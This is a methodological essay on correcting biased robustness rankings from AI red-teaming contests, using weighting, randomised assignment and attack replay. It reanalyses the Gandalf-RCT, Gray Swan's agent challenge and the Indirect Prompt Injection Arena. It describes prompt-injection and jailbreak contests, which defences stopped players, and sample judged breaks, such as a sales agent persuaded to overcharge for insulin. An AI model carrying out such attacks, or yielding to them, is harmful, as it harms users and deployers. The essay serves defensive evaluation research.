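After weighting, model A has 110 breaks in 2,000 attempts, or 5.5%, and model B has 170, or 8.5%. The raw rates were 9.1% for A and 3.3% for B, so weighting reverses the order. Robins and colleagues call the weighted data a pseudopopulation, in which each person appears as several copies. In this pseudopopulation, experts make half of the attempts on each model.

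Standardisation gives the same answer more directly. The analyst calculates each group's break rate on a model, then averages the rates, weighting each by the group's share of all attempts. Experts and novices each made half of the 2,000 attempts, so A's standardised rate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%, and B's is 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 2% = 8.5%.

Standardisation and weighting always agree when the analyst calculates the propensities by counting within groups. They can differ when there are too many groups to count, because the analyst then needs a regression. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics, for example, produce over a million possible groups, most of them empty. Standardisation then depends on a good regression for who succeeds, while weighting depends on a good regression for who attacks which AI model. With 13 AI models, the regression for weighting would be a multinomial logistic regression,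 which predicts a choice among several options.

### What to adjust for

Rosenbaum and Rubin define the propensity score using only measurements made before the treatment. In a contest, these measurements describe the attacker as they were just before they chose the model.

| Usable | Not usable, because the target affects it |
|---|---|
| Breaks and failures on other models before the choice | Breaks on the target |
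| Experience before the contest | Total breaks or prize money at the end |
| Contest week or wave | Number of attempts on the target |
| Behaviour, if the attacker chose it first | Whether the attacker submitted the attempt for judging |

Comparing people who made equal numbers of attempts on the target can be especially misleading. Suppose everyone keeps going until their first break and then stops. People who made exactly five attempts then have a success rate of one in five, whatever model they attacked, so an analyst would conclude that all models are equally robust.

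The behaviour an attacker attempts can either influence their choice of model or depend on it. An attacker might decide to steal a medical record and then look for a suitable model, or settle on a model and then try different behaviours to find its weak spot. The analyst can avoid guessing which came first by treating the model and the behaviour as one joint choice, and then weighting so that every model faces the same mix of behaviours.

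Past success is probably the best available measure of an attacker's skill, but it needs a cut-off date before the attacker's first attempt on the target. If an attacker learned a trick on the target and then used it to break three other models, those three breaks partly reflect the target, not just the attacker's skill.

### A few attempts with large weights

Weighting makes the estimates less precise. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted attempts that would give about the same precision:

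effective sample size = (Σ w)² ÷ Σ w²

For model A, this is 2,000² ÷ 11,111 = 360, so the 1,000 attempts give about as much precision as 360 equally weighted ones. If a real contest had produced these counts, B's weighted rate would be 3.0 percentage points higher than A's, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 6.8 even if all attempts were independent. The raw rates would put A between 3.7 and 7.9 points above B. Weighting would therefore correct the direction of the difference, but the ranking would still be uncertain because the interval includes zero.

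With more extreme choices, the estimate can depend on a few people. If novices had a 1% chance of attacking A, and experts a 99% chance, then A's 1,000 attempts would include ten by novices, each with a weight of 100. The effective sample size would be 40, and one more break by a novice would raise A's rate by five percentage points.

Analysts often trim the weights, which means capping them at a maximum. This makes the estimate more stable but brings back some of the bias. With a maximum of 5 in the expert and novice log, A's effective sample size rises from 360 to 623. But A's rate becomes 7.0% and B's 6.3%, which puts the models back in the wrong order. An analyst who trims should report the ranking at several maximums.

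Errors in the propensities have a similar effect. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) shows that each observation gets the right weight multiplied by the true propensity and divided by the estimated one. If novices have a 10% chance of attacking A but the analyst estimates 20%, novices count half as much as they should. The paper also notes that overestimating small propensities can still be worthwhile if it makes the estimate stable enough.

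Doubly robust estimation combines weighting with predictions of success, which could come from a skill model. For every attempt in the log, the analyst predicts the chance of a break on model A. The analyst then corrects these predictions using the attempts that were on A:

rate for A = average of [prediction + 1(M = A) × weight × (outcome − prediction)]

Suppose the predictions are wrong and give everyone a 5% chance of breaking A. The weighted data contain 100 breaks by experts and 10 by novices, while the predictions imply 50 for each group. The correction adds a net 10 breaks in 2,000 attempts, which raises the estimate from 5% to the correct 5.5%. If the predictions are right and the weights are wrong, the corrections average out to zero within each group, and the estimate is again 5.5%. The method needs only one of the two to be right, but its estimate is not guaranteed to be correct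 when both are wrong, and an unrecorded kind of skill can easily make both wrong.

### Where researchers have used such weights

An experiment with film ratings shows that the method can correct a wrong ranking. People mostly rate films they expect to like, so bad ratings are missing from the data. Schnabel and colleagues built a dataset containing every viewer's rating of every film, then revealed 5% of the ratings in a way that imitated this habit. They tested two invented sets of predictions, one that gave five stars to some one-star films and another that gave five stars to some four-star films.

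| | True average error | Unweighted estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five stars instead of one | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Five stars instead of four | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The unweighted estimates ranked the worse predictions first, because the data contained few one-star ratings. In this test, the researchers knew the true propensities. When they instead estimated the propensities from smaller and smaller random samples of ratings, the weighted estimates were never worse than the unweighted ones.

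Their experiment with an imitation coat shop is more like a contest. Each of 290 people rated 24 coats they chose themselves and 16 that the researchers picked at random. The researchers estimated propensities from the shoppers' age, gender, location and interest in fashion, and from features of the coats. Weighting the self-chosen ratings reduced the squared error in predicting the random ones by 9%. On a set of song ratings, where a small random sample helped to estimate the propensities, the reduction was 48%. The datasets differ in other ways, but a contest organiser who has only a few facts about each attacker should probably expect the smaller improvement.

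No published ranking of AI models from an attack contest appears to use weights to adjust for attackers' choices. Dziemian and colleagues and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* both rank models by raw attack success rate (ASR). *Gandalf the Red* adjusts for confounding, but to compare kinds of attack rather than models.

The closest precedent is *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which ranks chatbots by popularity. Visitors to a website compared answers from two anonymous models and voted for the better one. The site deliberately showed some pairs more often, mainly those whose results were still uncertain. *Chatbot Arena* divides each vote's contribution by the probability of showing that pair, so that the scores describe a contest in which all pairs are equally common.

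This is much easier than weighting an attack log, because the site chose the pairs and so knew the probability of each one. But the site may not have used the weights in its live ranking. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) describes the site's scores as coming from an unweighted model, apart from an adjustment for ties.

### Attackers who switch after failing

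A single propensity score per person isn't enough when people choose targets repeatedly. Suppose 1,000 attackers, half of them skilled, each make one attempt on a model called Pine, then choose either Pine or another model, Maple, for a second attempt on a new behaviour. The two models are equally robust. Skilled attackers succeed 50% of the time on either model, and the others succeed 10% of the time. After a failure, 80% of attackers switch to Maple, but after a success only 20% do.

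| First attempt on Pine | Second attempt on Pine | Second attempt on Maple |
|---|---|---|
| Break | 240 people, 200 skilled | 60 people, 50 skilled |
| No break | 140 people, 50 skilled | 560 people, 200 skilled |

On the second attempt, people break Pine 36% of the time and Maple 26%. Maple looks more robust only because people who failed on Pine, mostly the less skilled, switched to it.

Weighting by the first result fixes this. On Maple, people who had broken Pine get a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, and those who had failed get 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. On Pine, the two weights are swapped. Both models then have a 30% break rate. The log doesn't need to record skill here, because skill affects the choice only through the first result.

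In a real contest, people start on different models and switch many times. Adding the number of earlier failures to an ordinary regression doesn't correct for this, because failures depend on the model as well as the person. Suppose skilled and unskilled people start in equal numbers on each of two models. On the robust model, skilled attackers succeed 10% of the time and unskilled attackers 1%. On the weak one, the rates are 50% and 5%. After one attempt, skilled people make up 48% of those who failed on the robust model but only 34% of those who failed on the weak one, so people with one failure on the robust model are more skilled on average than people with one failure on the weak model.

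Robins and colleagues describe the same difficulty with AZT, an early HIV drug. Doctors tended to start it when a patient's count of certain immune cells fell, so researchers had to adjust for the count. But earlier doses of AZT also changed the count, so including the count in an ordinary regression could bias the drug's estimated effect. Their solution is a marginal structural model, which describes the average outcome that would follow from each possible history of treatment. They use the cell count to calculate weights and leave it out of the regression.

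In a contest, an attacker's weight is a product over all the choices made so far:

weight = Π P(choice | earlier choices) ÷ P(choice | earlier choices, earlier results, recorded characteristics)

The weighted log can then estimate, for example, how often people would break Maple in their third session after spending two sessions on Pine. The numerator stabilises the weights by keeping each ratio close to 1 if earlier results have little effect on what people do next. Without it, someone who made 20 choices, each with a probability of 0.8, would have a weight of 87. An analyst can also limit the number of terms by treating each session, rather than each attempt, as one choice.

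Overlap now has to hold at every step, and scoring rules can easily prevent that. Repeat breaks earned nothing in the 2025 Agent Red Teaming Challenge, so nearly everyone may have left a target after breaking it. If so, weights can't replace the missing repeat attempts.

### Attackers who give up

Quitting is also a choice, so the same weighting method applies. When attackers quit because a model looks too hard to break, statisticians call the censoring informative, and the Kaplan-Meier estimate is biased.

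Suppose 200 attackers have each made ten failed attempts on a model. Half have seen replies that suggest progress, such as partial compliance, and half have seen only flat refusals. Most of the first group continue until they break the model or reach attempt 20, while most of the second group quit.

| Replies so far | Attackers | Continued | Broke the model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some progress | 100 | 80 | 24 | 1.25 |
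| Flat refusals | 100 | 20 | 1 | 5 |

The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the share broken by attempt 20 is 25/100, or 25%. Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting gives each person who continued a weight of 1 divided by the chance that someone with the same replies would continue. The weighted total is 24 × 1.25 + 1 × 5 = 35 breaks among 200 attackers, or 17.5%.

The difference could change a ranking. Suppose another model has a true rate of 20%, and people quit it for reasons unrelated to their progress. Its Kaplan-Meier estimate would be 20%, against 25% for the first model, so it would look more robust although it's weaker. More generally, the unweighted curve makes models look less robust than they are when they discourage people who were unlikely to succeed.

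Over a longer sequence, the weight at attempt k is again a product:

weight = Π 1 ÷ P(continues after attempt j | history up to j), for every j before k

Robins and colleagues treat leaving a study as one more treatment that varies over time, and multiply the weights for leaving by the weights for treatment choice. The history used to estimate the weights for leaving should include whatever might make someone leave, such as the last few replies, the time since the previous attempt and whether a prize is still available. Organisers therefore have good reason to keep the models' replies as well as the verdicts. One more break among the 20 people who persisted after flat refusals would raise the estimate by 2.5 percentage points, so the weights for leaving can also become unstable.

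### Reasons that the log doesn't record

If the log doesn't show why people quit, the analyst can still calculate worst-case bounds. In the example, 100 people quit. The share broken by attempt 20 is 12.5% (25 out of 200) if none of them would have succeeded by then, and 62.5% (125 out of 200) if all of them would have.

Bozdemir and colleagues report enough to bound the success rate for the last challenge in their contest. Of the 217 active players, 74 solved it, 96 tried and failed, and 47 never tried. The success rate among those who tried was 44%. If all 217 had tried, it would have been between 34%, if none of the 47 had succeeded, and 56%, if all of them had. These figures exclude the 287 of 504 registered players who never became active.

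Bounds are much less useful when the rates are small. If every behaviour in the Arena counts equally, the eight that the text-only models couldn't attempt make up 22% of the average, so the bounds on a text-only model's break rate would be 22 percentage points apart. The models' ASRs ranged only from 0.5% to 8.5%.

A mild assumption can narrow the bounds a great deal. In the quitting example, let θ be how likely quitters were to succeed compared with people who saw similar replies and continued. Then

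share broken by attempt 20 = (25 + 10θ) ÷ 200

If quitters would never have succeeded, θ is 0 and the share is 12.5%. If they were as likely to succeed as similar people who continued, θ is 1 and the share is the weighted estimate of 17.5%. Quitters were probably no more likely to succeed than similar people who continued, so the true share is likely between these two figures. The Kaplan-Meier figure of 25% would require them to have been two and a half times as likely to succeed.

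A sensitivity analysis for target choice works in much the same way. Robins and colleagues stress that no method can remove the bias from an unrecorded cause without strong extra assumptions, but the analyst can calculate how large that cause would have to be. After weighting, B's break rate was 8.5 ÷ 5.5 = 1.55 times A's. Suppose some experts and some novices had practised on another platform, which multiplied their chance of a break by k on either model. If a share f_A of the people attacking A had practised, and a share f_B of those attacking B, then equally robust models would have break rates in the ratio

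B's rate ÷ A's rate = [1 + (k − 1)f_B] ÷ [1 + (k − 1)f_A]

If 20% of the people attacking A had practised, these are the shares on B that would produce the whole gap:

| Practice multiplies success by | Share of B's attackers who would need to have practised |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | Impossible |
| 2 | 85% |
| 3 | 58% |
| 5 | 45% |

How reassuring these numbers are depends on how much attackers' skill varies. Experts in this log succeed about eight to ten times as often as novices, so a threefold difference within each group is plausible. It's less plausible that practised attackers would be almost three times as common on B, unless something such as a bounty drew them there.

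The same formula shows that differences in practice can explain small gaps in a published ranking more easily than large ones. In the Arena, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ASR was 17 times that of Claude Opus 4.5. Even if practice made people 20 times as successful, it could produce that gap between equally robust models only if nearly everyone attacking Gemini had practised and fewer than 1% of those attacking Opus had. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ASR was only twice that of Opus. Practice that made people five times as successful could produce this smaller gap if 45% of those attacking Sonnet had practised and 10% of those attacking Opus had.

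## Contest designs that balance effort in advance

Weighting can correct a ranking only if the log records what made attackers choose their targets and give up. Organisers can avoid part of this problem by controlling who attacks which model, and for how long. The main designs remove different distortions:

| Design | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Skilled attackers gathering on one model | Quitting, learning, reused attacks |
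| Hidden and shuffled names | Choices based on a model's reputation | Choices based on its replies |
| Fixed budgets | Differences in patience | Careless attempts that only fill a quota |
| Rotation across models | Differences in skill between the models' attackers | Tricks carried from one model to the next |
| Adaptive allocation with recorded probabilities | Too little data on models that are hard to rank | Changes over time, unless the analyst corrects for them |
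| Replay | Choice, patience and skill during the comparison | The choice of which attacks to replay |

### Random assignment

When software assigns each attacker a model at random, experts and novices spread evenly across the models, apart from chance. So do people who practised elsewhere, even though the log doesn't record practice. In the earlier example where experts gathered on model A, random assignment would on average have ranked the two models correctly if everyone made the same number of attempts, without anyone needing to identify the experts.

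Attackers can still quit, and if beginners abandon a hard model sooner than an easy one, the later attempts on the hard model come mostly from experts. Medical trials often handle dropouts with intention-to-treat analysis, which counts every patient in the group they were originally assigned to. A contest can do the same by dividing the number of people who broke a model by the number assigned to it, including those who left early. This keeps the comparison fair, but a model that isn't hard to break can then score well because it discourages attackers.

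Random assignment can also make a prize contest unfair. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys et al., 2025) describes a contest that gave each of 947 players one of seven models at random and kept them on it throughout. The leaderboard ranked players by total score regardless of their model, so players with weak models could reach the top more easily. Ranking players only against others with the same model would fix this.

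### A randomised password game

*Gandalf the Red* reports a large randomised experiment. From October 1 to November 7, 2024, the security company Lakera ran a special version of its password game called Gandalf-RCT (for "randomised controlled trial"). The software assigned each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three setups: a general chatbot, a text summariser, or a chatbot that was supposed to discuss only wizards.

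Each player then tried to extract a password at a series of levels. Level A had no defence, and level B added a short instruction to the model. The three middle levels came in random order. C1 blocked messages containing certain words, C2 used a second call to the same model to check for leaks, and C3 gave the model a long, detailed instruction. Level D combined these defences.

The dataset contains 279,675 prompts in 36,286 sessions from 15,448 users, where a session is one player's work on one level. (An appendix gives slightly lower counts of 36,239 sessions and 15,402 users.) The researchers used two measures of security:

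Attacker failure rate (AFR) = sessions without a success ÷ all sessions

Attacks per exploit (APE) = prompts in successful sessions ÷ successful sessions

These are the results for the general chatbot, with the AFR first and the APE in brackets:

| Level | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no defence | 0.10 (1.4) | 0.11 (1.5) | 0.11 (1.4) |
| B: short instruction | 0.21 (4.3) | 0.38 (7.1) | 0.20 (4.7) |
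| C1: word filter | 0.52 (21.1) | 0.66 (22.3) | 0.43 (16.4) |
| C2: leak check | 0.15 (4.4) | 0.56 (16.3) | 0.39 (13.9) |
| C3: long instruction | 0.82 (28.2) | 0.88 (35.4) | 0.93 (33.9) |
| D: combined | 0.81 (42.1) | 1.00 (no successes) | 0.78 (86.6) |

The long instruction stopped far more players than the leak check did, but Lakera had put more work into the instruction, so the experiment doesn't show that instructions are the better type of defence.

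Neither measure corrects for quitting. The AFR counts someone who left after two prompts the same as someone who left after two hundred. The APE excludes failed sessions, which can make a strong defence look weak. With the summariser, GPT-4o-mini at level D had an APE of 2.0, close to the 1.3 for no defence. Yet 83% of sessions failed, so the 2.0 probably comes from a few lucky or very skilled players.

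### Players who reach the later levels

Players had to pass level B before they saw the middle levels. The researchers warn that this requirement filters the players, probably in a way that depends on the model, so they say they can assess only how much security each middle level adds relative to level B. Random assignment made the three models' players similar at the start, but not after some players had dropped out.

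For the summariser, level B stopped 81% of sessions on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on GPT-4, but the failure rates at the word filter were almost equal, at 55% and 57%. GPT-4o-mini may really have lost its advantage there, or it may have faced better players because level B had removed more of the weak ones.

Selection even changes which setup looks hardest at level D. Among players who had passed all the middle levels, 2.9% beat D with the general chatbot and 6.3% with the summariser. Among all players, the shares were 0.7% and 0.4%. The general chatbot looks harder by the first comparison and the summariser by the second, because 24.4% of players got through the general chatbot's middle levels but only 6.3% got through the summariser's. (The AFRs at level D imply more successes than this, probably because many players who reached D never sent a prompt there.)

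Random order doesn't fully protect comparisons between the middle levels either. Players who meet the leak check second have already passed the word filter or the long instruction, whereas those who meet the long instruction second may have passed only the leak check, which was very easy on GPT-3.5. The leak check's later players are therefore more strongly selected. The cleanest comparison uses only the first middle level each player met. To compare models, an organiser could give everyone the same qualifying level on the same model, then assign the models at random.

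Players could also leave the experiment for the ordinary game. Even when Lakera showed the experiment to every visitor, only about 30% of prompts went to its levels. If people were more likely to leave after being assigned a hard model, those who stayed on it were no longer a random sample.

### Hidden names and rotation

Hiding the models' names prevents attackers from choosing a model, or trying harder on it, because of its reputation. This works better if each participant sees different aliases, as in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Organisers can also set rules that help keep the models anonymous. For the 2025 challenge, the rules in Gray Swan's *agent red teaming* allowed the company to disqualify people who tried to identify the models, and required participants to keep their breaks private until 30 days after the event.

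Contest rules can't stop attackers from recognising a model's writing style, and attackers can still tell how hard a model is to break when its name is hidden. If they are free to switch models, they can still leave after a few refusals. An organiser can at least test the blinding by asking participants at the end which model they think they attacked.

Rotation goes further by having everyone attack every model. This needs far fewer people, because each attacker's results on one model can be compared with their own results on the others. Suppose attackers' break rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and two models' average break rates differ by 3 points. If each person attacks one model, a contest needs about 350 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If everyone attacks both, and their break rates on the two models have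 a correlation of 0.8, it needs about 35.

The drawback is that attackers carry what they have learned to the next model. Suppose three groups attack models in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Each model comes first, second and third once, but B directly follows A in two of the three orders, while A never directly follows B. If A is very robust, many of B's attackers will have just practised on a hard target. Using all six possible orders balances this, as Gandalf-RCT did for its middle levels. Even then, carried-over attacks affect weak models more, because attacks that break robust models usually work on weak ones and the reverse is rare. Comparing only the first model that each person attacked avoids the problem but discards most of the data.

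### Forty red-teamers and five compute levels

OpenAI combined blinding, random order and rotation in the o1-preview test described earlier (*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, January 2025). The forty red-teamers didn't know which of the five compute levels (settings for how much computation the model used to answer) they were attacking. The researchers randomised the order of the levels and rotated people across batches of work, so that red-teamers tried a variety of tactics on every level.

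The red-teamers tried to get responses that broke OpenAI's policies on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm. They collected 20 successful prompts for each level, and reviewers checked these for severity and variety. The researchers then tried each level's prompts on the other four levels, so every level was tested with 80 prompts that had worked on another level.

| Compute level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
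|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Successful transferred attacks | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Because every level required 20 successes, no level's figure could be the result of people giving up early. But with only 20 successes per level, the estimates are imprecise. If every attempt at a given level had the same independent chance of success, the 95% interval for the 11.6-attempt difference between the lowest and highest levels would be about 1 to 22. The middle three levels are indistinguishable from each other, and the highest isn't clearly better than them.

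The transfer results may also exaggerate the lowest level's weakness. The researchers tested each level only on prompts from the other four, so the lowest level faced prompts from the four levels above it and the highest faced prompts from the four below. If prompts that work against more computation are generally stronger, the lowest level had the harder test.

Blinding was relatively easy here because the five targets were versions of the same model, with presumably similar writing styles. But more computation usually makes responses slower, so red-teamers may have guessed a target's computation level from the delay if the interface didn't hide it.

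### Fixed budgets

A fixed budget of attempts prevents a model from looking robust just because its attackers gave up early. To measure the chance of a break within 20 attempts, the organiser should have everyone continue until they succeed or have made 20 attempts. To measure the success rate per attempt, the organiser should have everyone make all 20, even after a success, preferably with a new attack each time. Under a time limit, people who type quickly would make more attempts, and models that answer quickly would face more.

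A quota doesn't guarantee effort, though. Someone who has run out of ideas after eight attempts may send twelve careless ones to finish.

Equal budgets also discard much of enthusiasts' work. In the Arena, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, which leaves an average of about 79 attempts for each of the other 414. If Gray Swan had capped everyone at 79, it would have collected at most about 37,000 attempts instead of 271,588. A better compromise might be to let people continue as long as they like, but in blocks of, for example, five attempts on every model. Enthusiasts would still influence the results more than other participants, but their influence would be the same for every model.

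A program can apply a set amount of effort to each target, while a person may lose interest and stop early. *AutoPI* (2026) uses the same AI model to write and judge attacks on every target, so that differences in results reflect the targets' robustness and not the attacker's strength. But this attacker, Qwen3.6-35B, is also one of the two targets, and a model may be unusually good or bad at exploiting its own weaknesses.

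An automated attacker is also hard to keep fixed for long. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models and used a newer attacker, because the original was no longer the strongest available. The study acknowledges that its comparison of Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 therefore compares target-attacker pairs rather than the models alone.

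### Adaptive allocation

Giving every model the same number of attempts is inefficient because some pairs of models are much harder to rank than others. If attempts are independent, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between attack success rates of 8% and 5% requires about 1,050 attempts on each model. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, it requires about 4,700 on each. An organiser can save effort by checking results during the contest and sending more attackers to the models whose order is still uncertain.

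This remains fair if software makes the assignment at random and records the probability of each choice. Lakera did something similar in Gandalf-RCT. It first assigned GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 in the ratio 6:3:1, and the three setups (general chatbot, summariser and wizard chatbot) equally. On October 23, after checking which combinations had too little data, the researchers changed the ratios to 2:3:3 for the models and 2:5:4 for the setups.

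The change raised GPT-4's share of new players from 10% to 37.5% and cut GPT-3.5's from 60% to 25%. If equal numbers of players had joined before and after the change, 79% of GPT-4's players would have joined after it, compared with 29% of GPT-3.5's. Anything else that changed during the experiment would therefore have affected the models unequally. For example, until October 21, a bug put a wrong password next to the right one in the general chatbot's long instruction. The researchers believe this made little difference, but they didn't investigate it.

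Because Lakera published the ratios, an analyst can compare the models separately before and after October 23, or weight each player by the inverse of their assignment probability. The second method works only if every model always has some chance of being assigned, so an organiser should keep sending a few attackers even to models whose rank seems settled. These attackers' results also show whether attackers have improved since the contest began.

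### Replaying attacks after the contest

A replay runs one fixed set of recorded attacks against every model, so nobody can pick an easy target or give up. After the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks, having sampled up to nine for each combination of model and behaviour. They ran them against the 13 models from the contest and two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 that answers without reasoning first. Models that couldn't process images were tested on 2,449 of the attacks.

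| Target | Attacks it contributed | Success rate in the replay |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | 315 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 344 | 45% |
| Kimi K2, no reasoning | 0 | 35% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 211 | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 2.5% |

Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model in both the contest and the replay. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the least robust in the contest but did better than Qwen3 VL and Nova 1 Premier in the replay.

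These results don't necessarily conflict, because a replay measures how well a model resists known attacks, not how much effort it takes to find a new one. Success rates are much higher in the replay than in the contest because every attack had already worked somewhere. Perhaps attackers found it easy to develop attacks for Gemini that failed on other models. The limit of nine attacks per behaviour also reduced the influence of any attack that people had reused many times on Gemini.

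Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack only once per target and acknowledge that a single run may be unreliable. The two-point gap between Qwen3 VL and Nova 1 Premier could easily be due to chance, especially because many of the attacks are similar.

### How the source attacks tilt a replay

Attacks from weak models dominate the replay set because those models broke more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro contributed almost eight times as many attacks as Opus. Without the limit of nine, it would have contributed over 25 times as many.

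A set like this can put two models in the wrong order. Suppose 300 attacks come from a weak model and 50 from a robust one, and they succeed at these rates on two other models, Larch and Yew:

| Source of the attacks | Larch | Yew |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model (300 attacks) | 40% | 20% |
| Robust model (50 attacks) | 10% | 50% |
| All attacks counted equally | 36% | 24% |
| Both sources counted equally | 25% | 35% |

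Yew looks more robust if every attack counts equally, and less robust if every source counts equally. Neither choice is always right. Counting attacks equally fits a setting where most attackers use tricks from weak models, while counting sources equally gives more weight to the rarer attacks that beat strong defences.

A model's own attacks also bias the result, because attackers developed them for that model. Dziemian and colleagues kept these attacks so that every target would face the same set. At least half of the 44 attacks developed against Opus worked on it again, so they account for at least 22 of the roughly 67 successes behind its 2.5% rate. Without those 44 attacks, its rate would be at most 1.7%. But if they were included and all 13 sources counted equally, its rate would be at least 4.7%.

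Opus's lead doesn't depend on this choice alone. Attacks from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 worked on Opus between 1% and 5% of the time, and on every other model in the contest more than 10% of the time.

Gemini 3 Pro wasn't in the contest, so none of the attacks were originally aimed at it. This advantage can't explain most of its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 344 attacks originally aimed at Gemini 2.5 Pro had worked on it again, the remaining attacks would have succeeded about 37% of the time, still more than twice the 16% rate against Gemini 3 Pro.

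Excluding each model's own attacks creates a new imbalance, as it did in the o1-preview test. Opus would face only attacks from weaker models, while the weaker models would still face the attacks that had beaten Opus. Comparing two models is fairer if both models' attacks are removed from both results. An organiser could also take the same number of attacks from each source, but Opus has only 44, so this would shrink the set from 2,679 attacks to 572.

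Bazinska and colleagues instead chose attacks that worked across models. They replayed all 10,935 successful attacks from their contest on its seven models and selected the seven with the highest average score at each of 30 levels. They then ran the resulting 210 attacks five times each on 34 models. An attack that worked on only one model was unlikely to be selected, so models are penalized less for being popular targets. The contest's seven models may still look somewhat weaker than models that weren't in the contest, because the attacks had to do well against those seven to be chosen.

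The ranking changed little when Bazinska and colleagues varied the selection, but the quality of the attacks mattered most. Their confidence intervals cover only the randomness in the models' responses, not the uncertainty from using these 210 attacks rather than another 210.

Attackers also can't adapt in a replay. *Gandalf the Red* reports sending old prompts to GPT-4o, with no player able to respond to the model's answers. Leaked passwords were also hard to detect automatically, because there was no player to recognise a disguised password and enter it. A new model can therefore do well in a replay simply because nobody has tried to break it yet.

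### The price of assigning targets

People who enter contests for fun may not enjoy being told what to attack. Gray Swan's community had about 15,000 members on Discord in October 2026, but its chief executive told Kahn that the community would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked hard to keep people engaged. Lakera's researchers worried that a much stronger model would discourage players, but didn't test this thoroughly. Assigned targets may suit paid red-teamers better. Gray Swan also runs private contests with vetted participants, and could presumably require them to follow a schedule.

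Attackers may also find more breaks when they choose their own targets. Suppose two attackers each succeed on 10% of attempts against the model they know best and 2% against another. If they choose their targets, they average 10%. If they have to divide their attempts equally between the two models, they average 6%. Letting attackers choose therefore suits a developer who wants a long list of flaws to fix.

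Assigned targets are more informative than free choice for measuring how well a model resists a given amount of effort. Free choice is more realistic in some ways, since criminals often look for the weakest target, and a contest that forces people to attack a robust model may overstate how much attention it would get. But a contest with prizes is a poor guide to how many attacks a model will face, which also depends on how many people use it and what attackers can steal.

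Dziemian and colleagues want to design their next contest so that attackers' attention is less uneven. CAISI plans to use the Arena's data to advise on future contests.

One option is for the organiser to assign targets at first and then let participants choose their own. If each of the Arena's 464 participants had started with 50 compulsory attempts on a randomly assigned model, every model would have received about 1,800 attempts from a fair sample of attackers. A model that broke on 1% of attempts would have had only about 18 breaks, too few to separate it from close rivals but enough to distinguish it from a much weaker model. The organiser could rank the models by their first-stage results, use the free stage to look for more flaws, and replay attacks from both stages on every model.

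## How far published contest rankings hold up

Organisers can balance effort in future contests, but people already rely on rankings from past ones. The 2025 Agent Red Teaming Challenge and the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena both let attackers choose their targets. The published information on these contests is enough to show which parts of their rankings would probably stay the same with a different group of attackers or a few changed verdicts.

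### Five models in almost the same place

Developers have since replaced the models in the 2025 challenge, so its ranking is now mostly history, but it is easy to examine. Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard* gives breaks and attempts for all 22 models. These are the first nine and the last, as they stood in October 2025:

| Place | Model | Breaks | Attempts | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 1,636 | 112,513 | 1.45% |
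| 2 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,942 | 120,639 | 1.61% |
| 3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,838 | 99,401 | 1.85% |
| 4 | GPT-4o | 2,434 | 100,527 | 2.42% |
| 5 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2,281 | 93,069 | 2.45% |
| 6 | o3 | 361 | 14,724 | 2.45% |
| 7 | o1 | 2,082 | 81,610 | 2.55% |
| 8 | GPT-4.5 | 2,461 | 95,301 | 2.58% |
| 9 | "Spica" (anonymous) | 3,191 | 106,809 | 2.99% |
| 22 | Llama 3.3 70B | 5,000 | 77,145 | 6.48% |

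Only 0.16 percentage points separate fourth place from eighth. The sixth-place model, o3, would have placed fifth with one fewer break, fourth with five fewer, seventh with fifteen more, and eighth with twenty more.

Small differences in what attackers tried could easily reorder these five models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports a success rate of 5.7% for direct attacks, 27.1% for indirect attacks and 12.7% overall. (The contest's 62,000 breaks in 1.8 million attempts come to only 3.4%, so these figures must use a smaller denominator, perhaps submissions.) At these rates, switching a tenth of the attempts on a model from direct to indirect would raise its attack success rate by about two points, which is 17% of the overall rate. GPT-4.5's attack success rate is only 7% higher than GPT-4o's, a smaller difference than that switch would produce.

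Errors by the automated judges could also have changed the ranking. The same paper describes breaks that passed these judges without showing the intended behaviour. In one, the attacker had to make a model write in French, which its instructions forbade, and got it to repeat "week-end" 100 times. In another, the behaviour required a sales agent to knowingly overcharge for insulin, but the attacker persuaded it that the illegal price was legitimate. The paper doesn't report how common such cases were on each model. A difference between models of two false positives per thousand attempts would exceed the gap between fourth and eighth place.

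### The late arrival of o3

The rank of o3 is the least certain of the five. It received about 15,000 attempts, while most of the models near it received 80,000 to 100,000, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that its late entry may have inflated its ASR. In its May 2025 results, Gray Swan dated the o3 version April 3, 2024, presumably a slip for 2025. The contest ended on April 6, so o3 may have been available for only the last four days.

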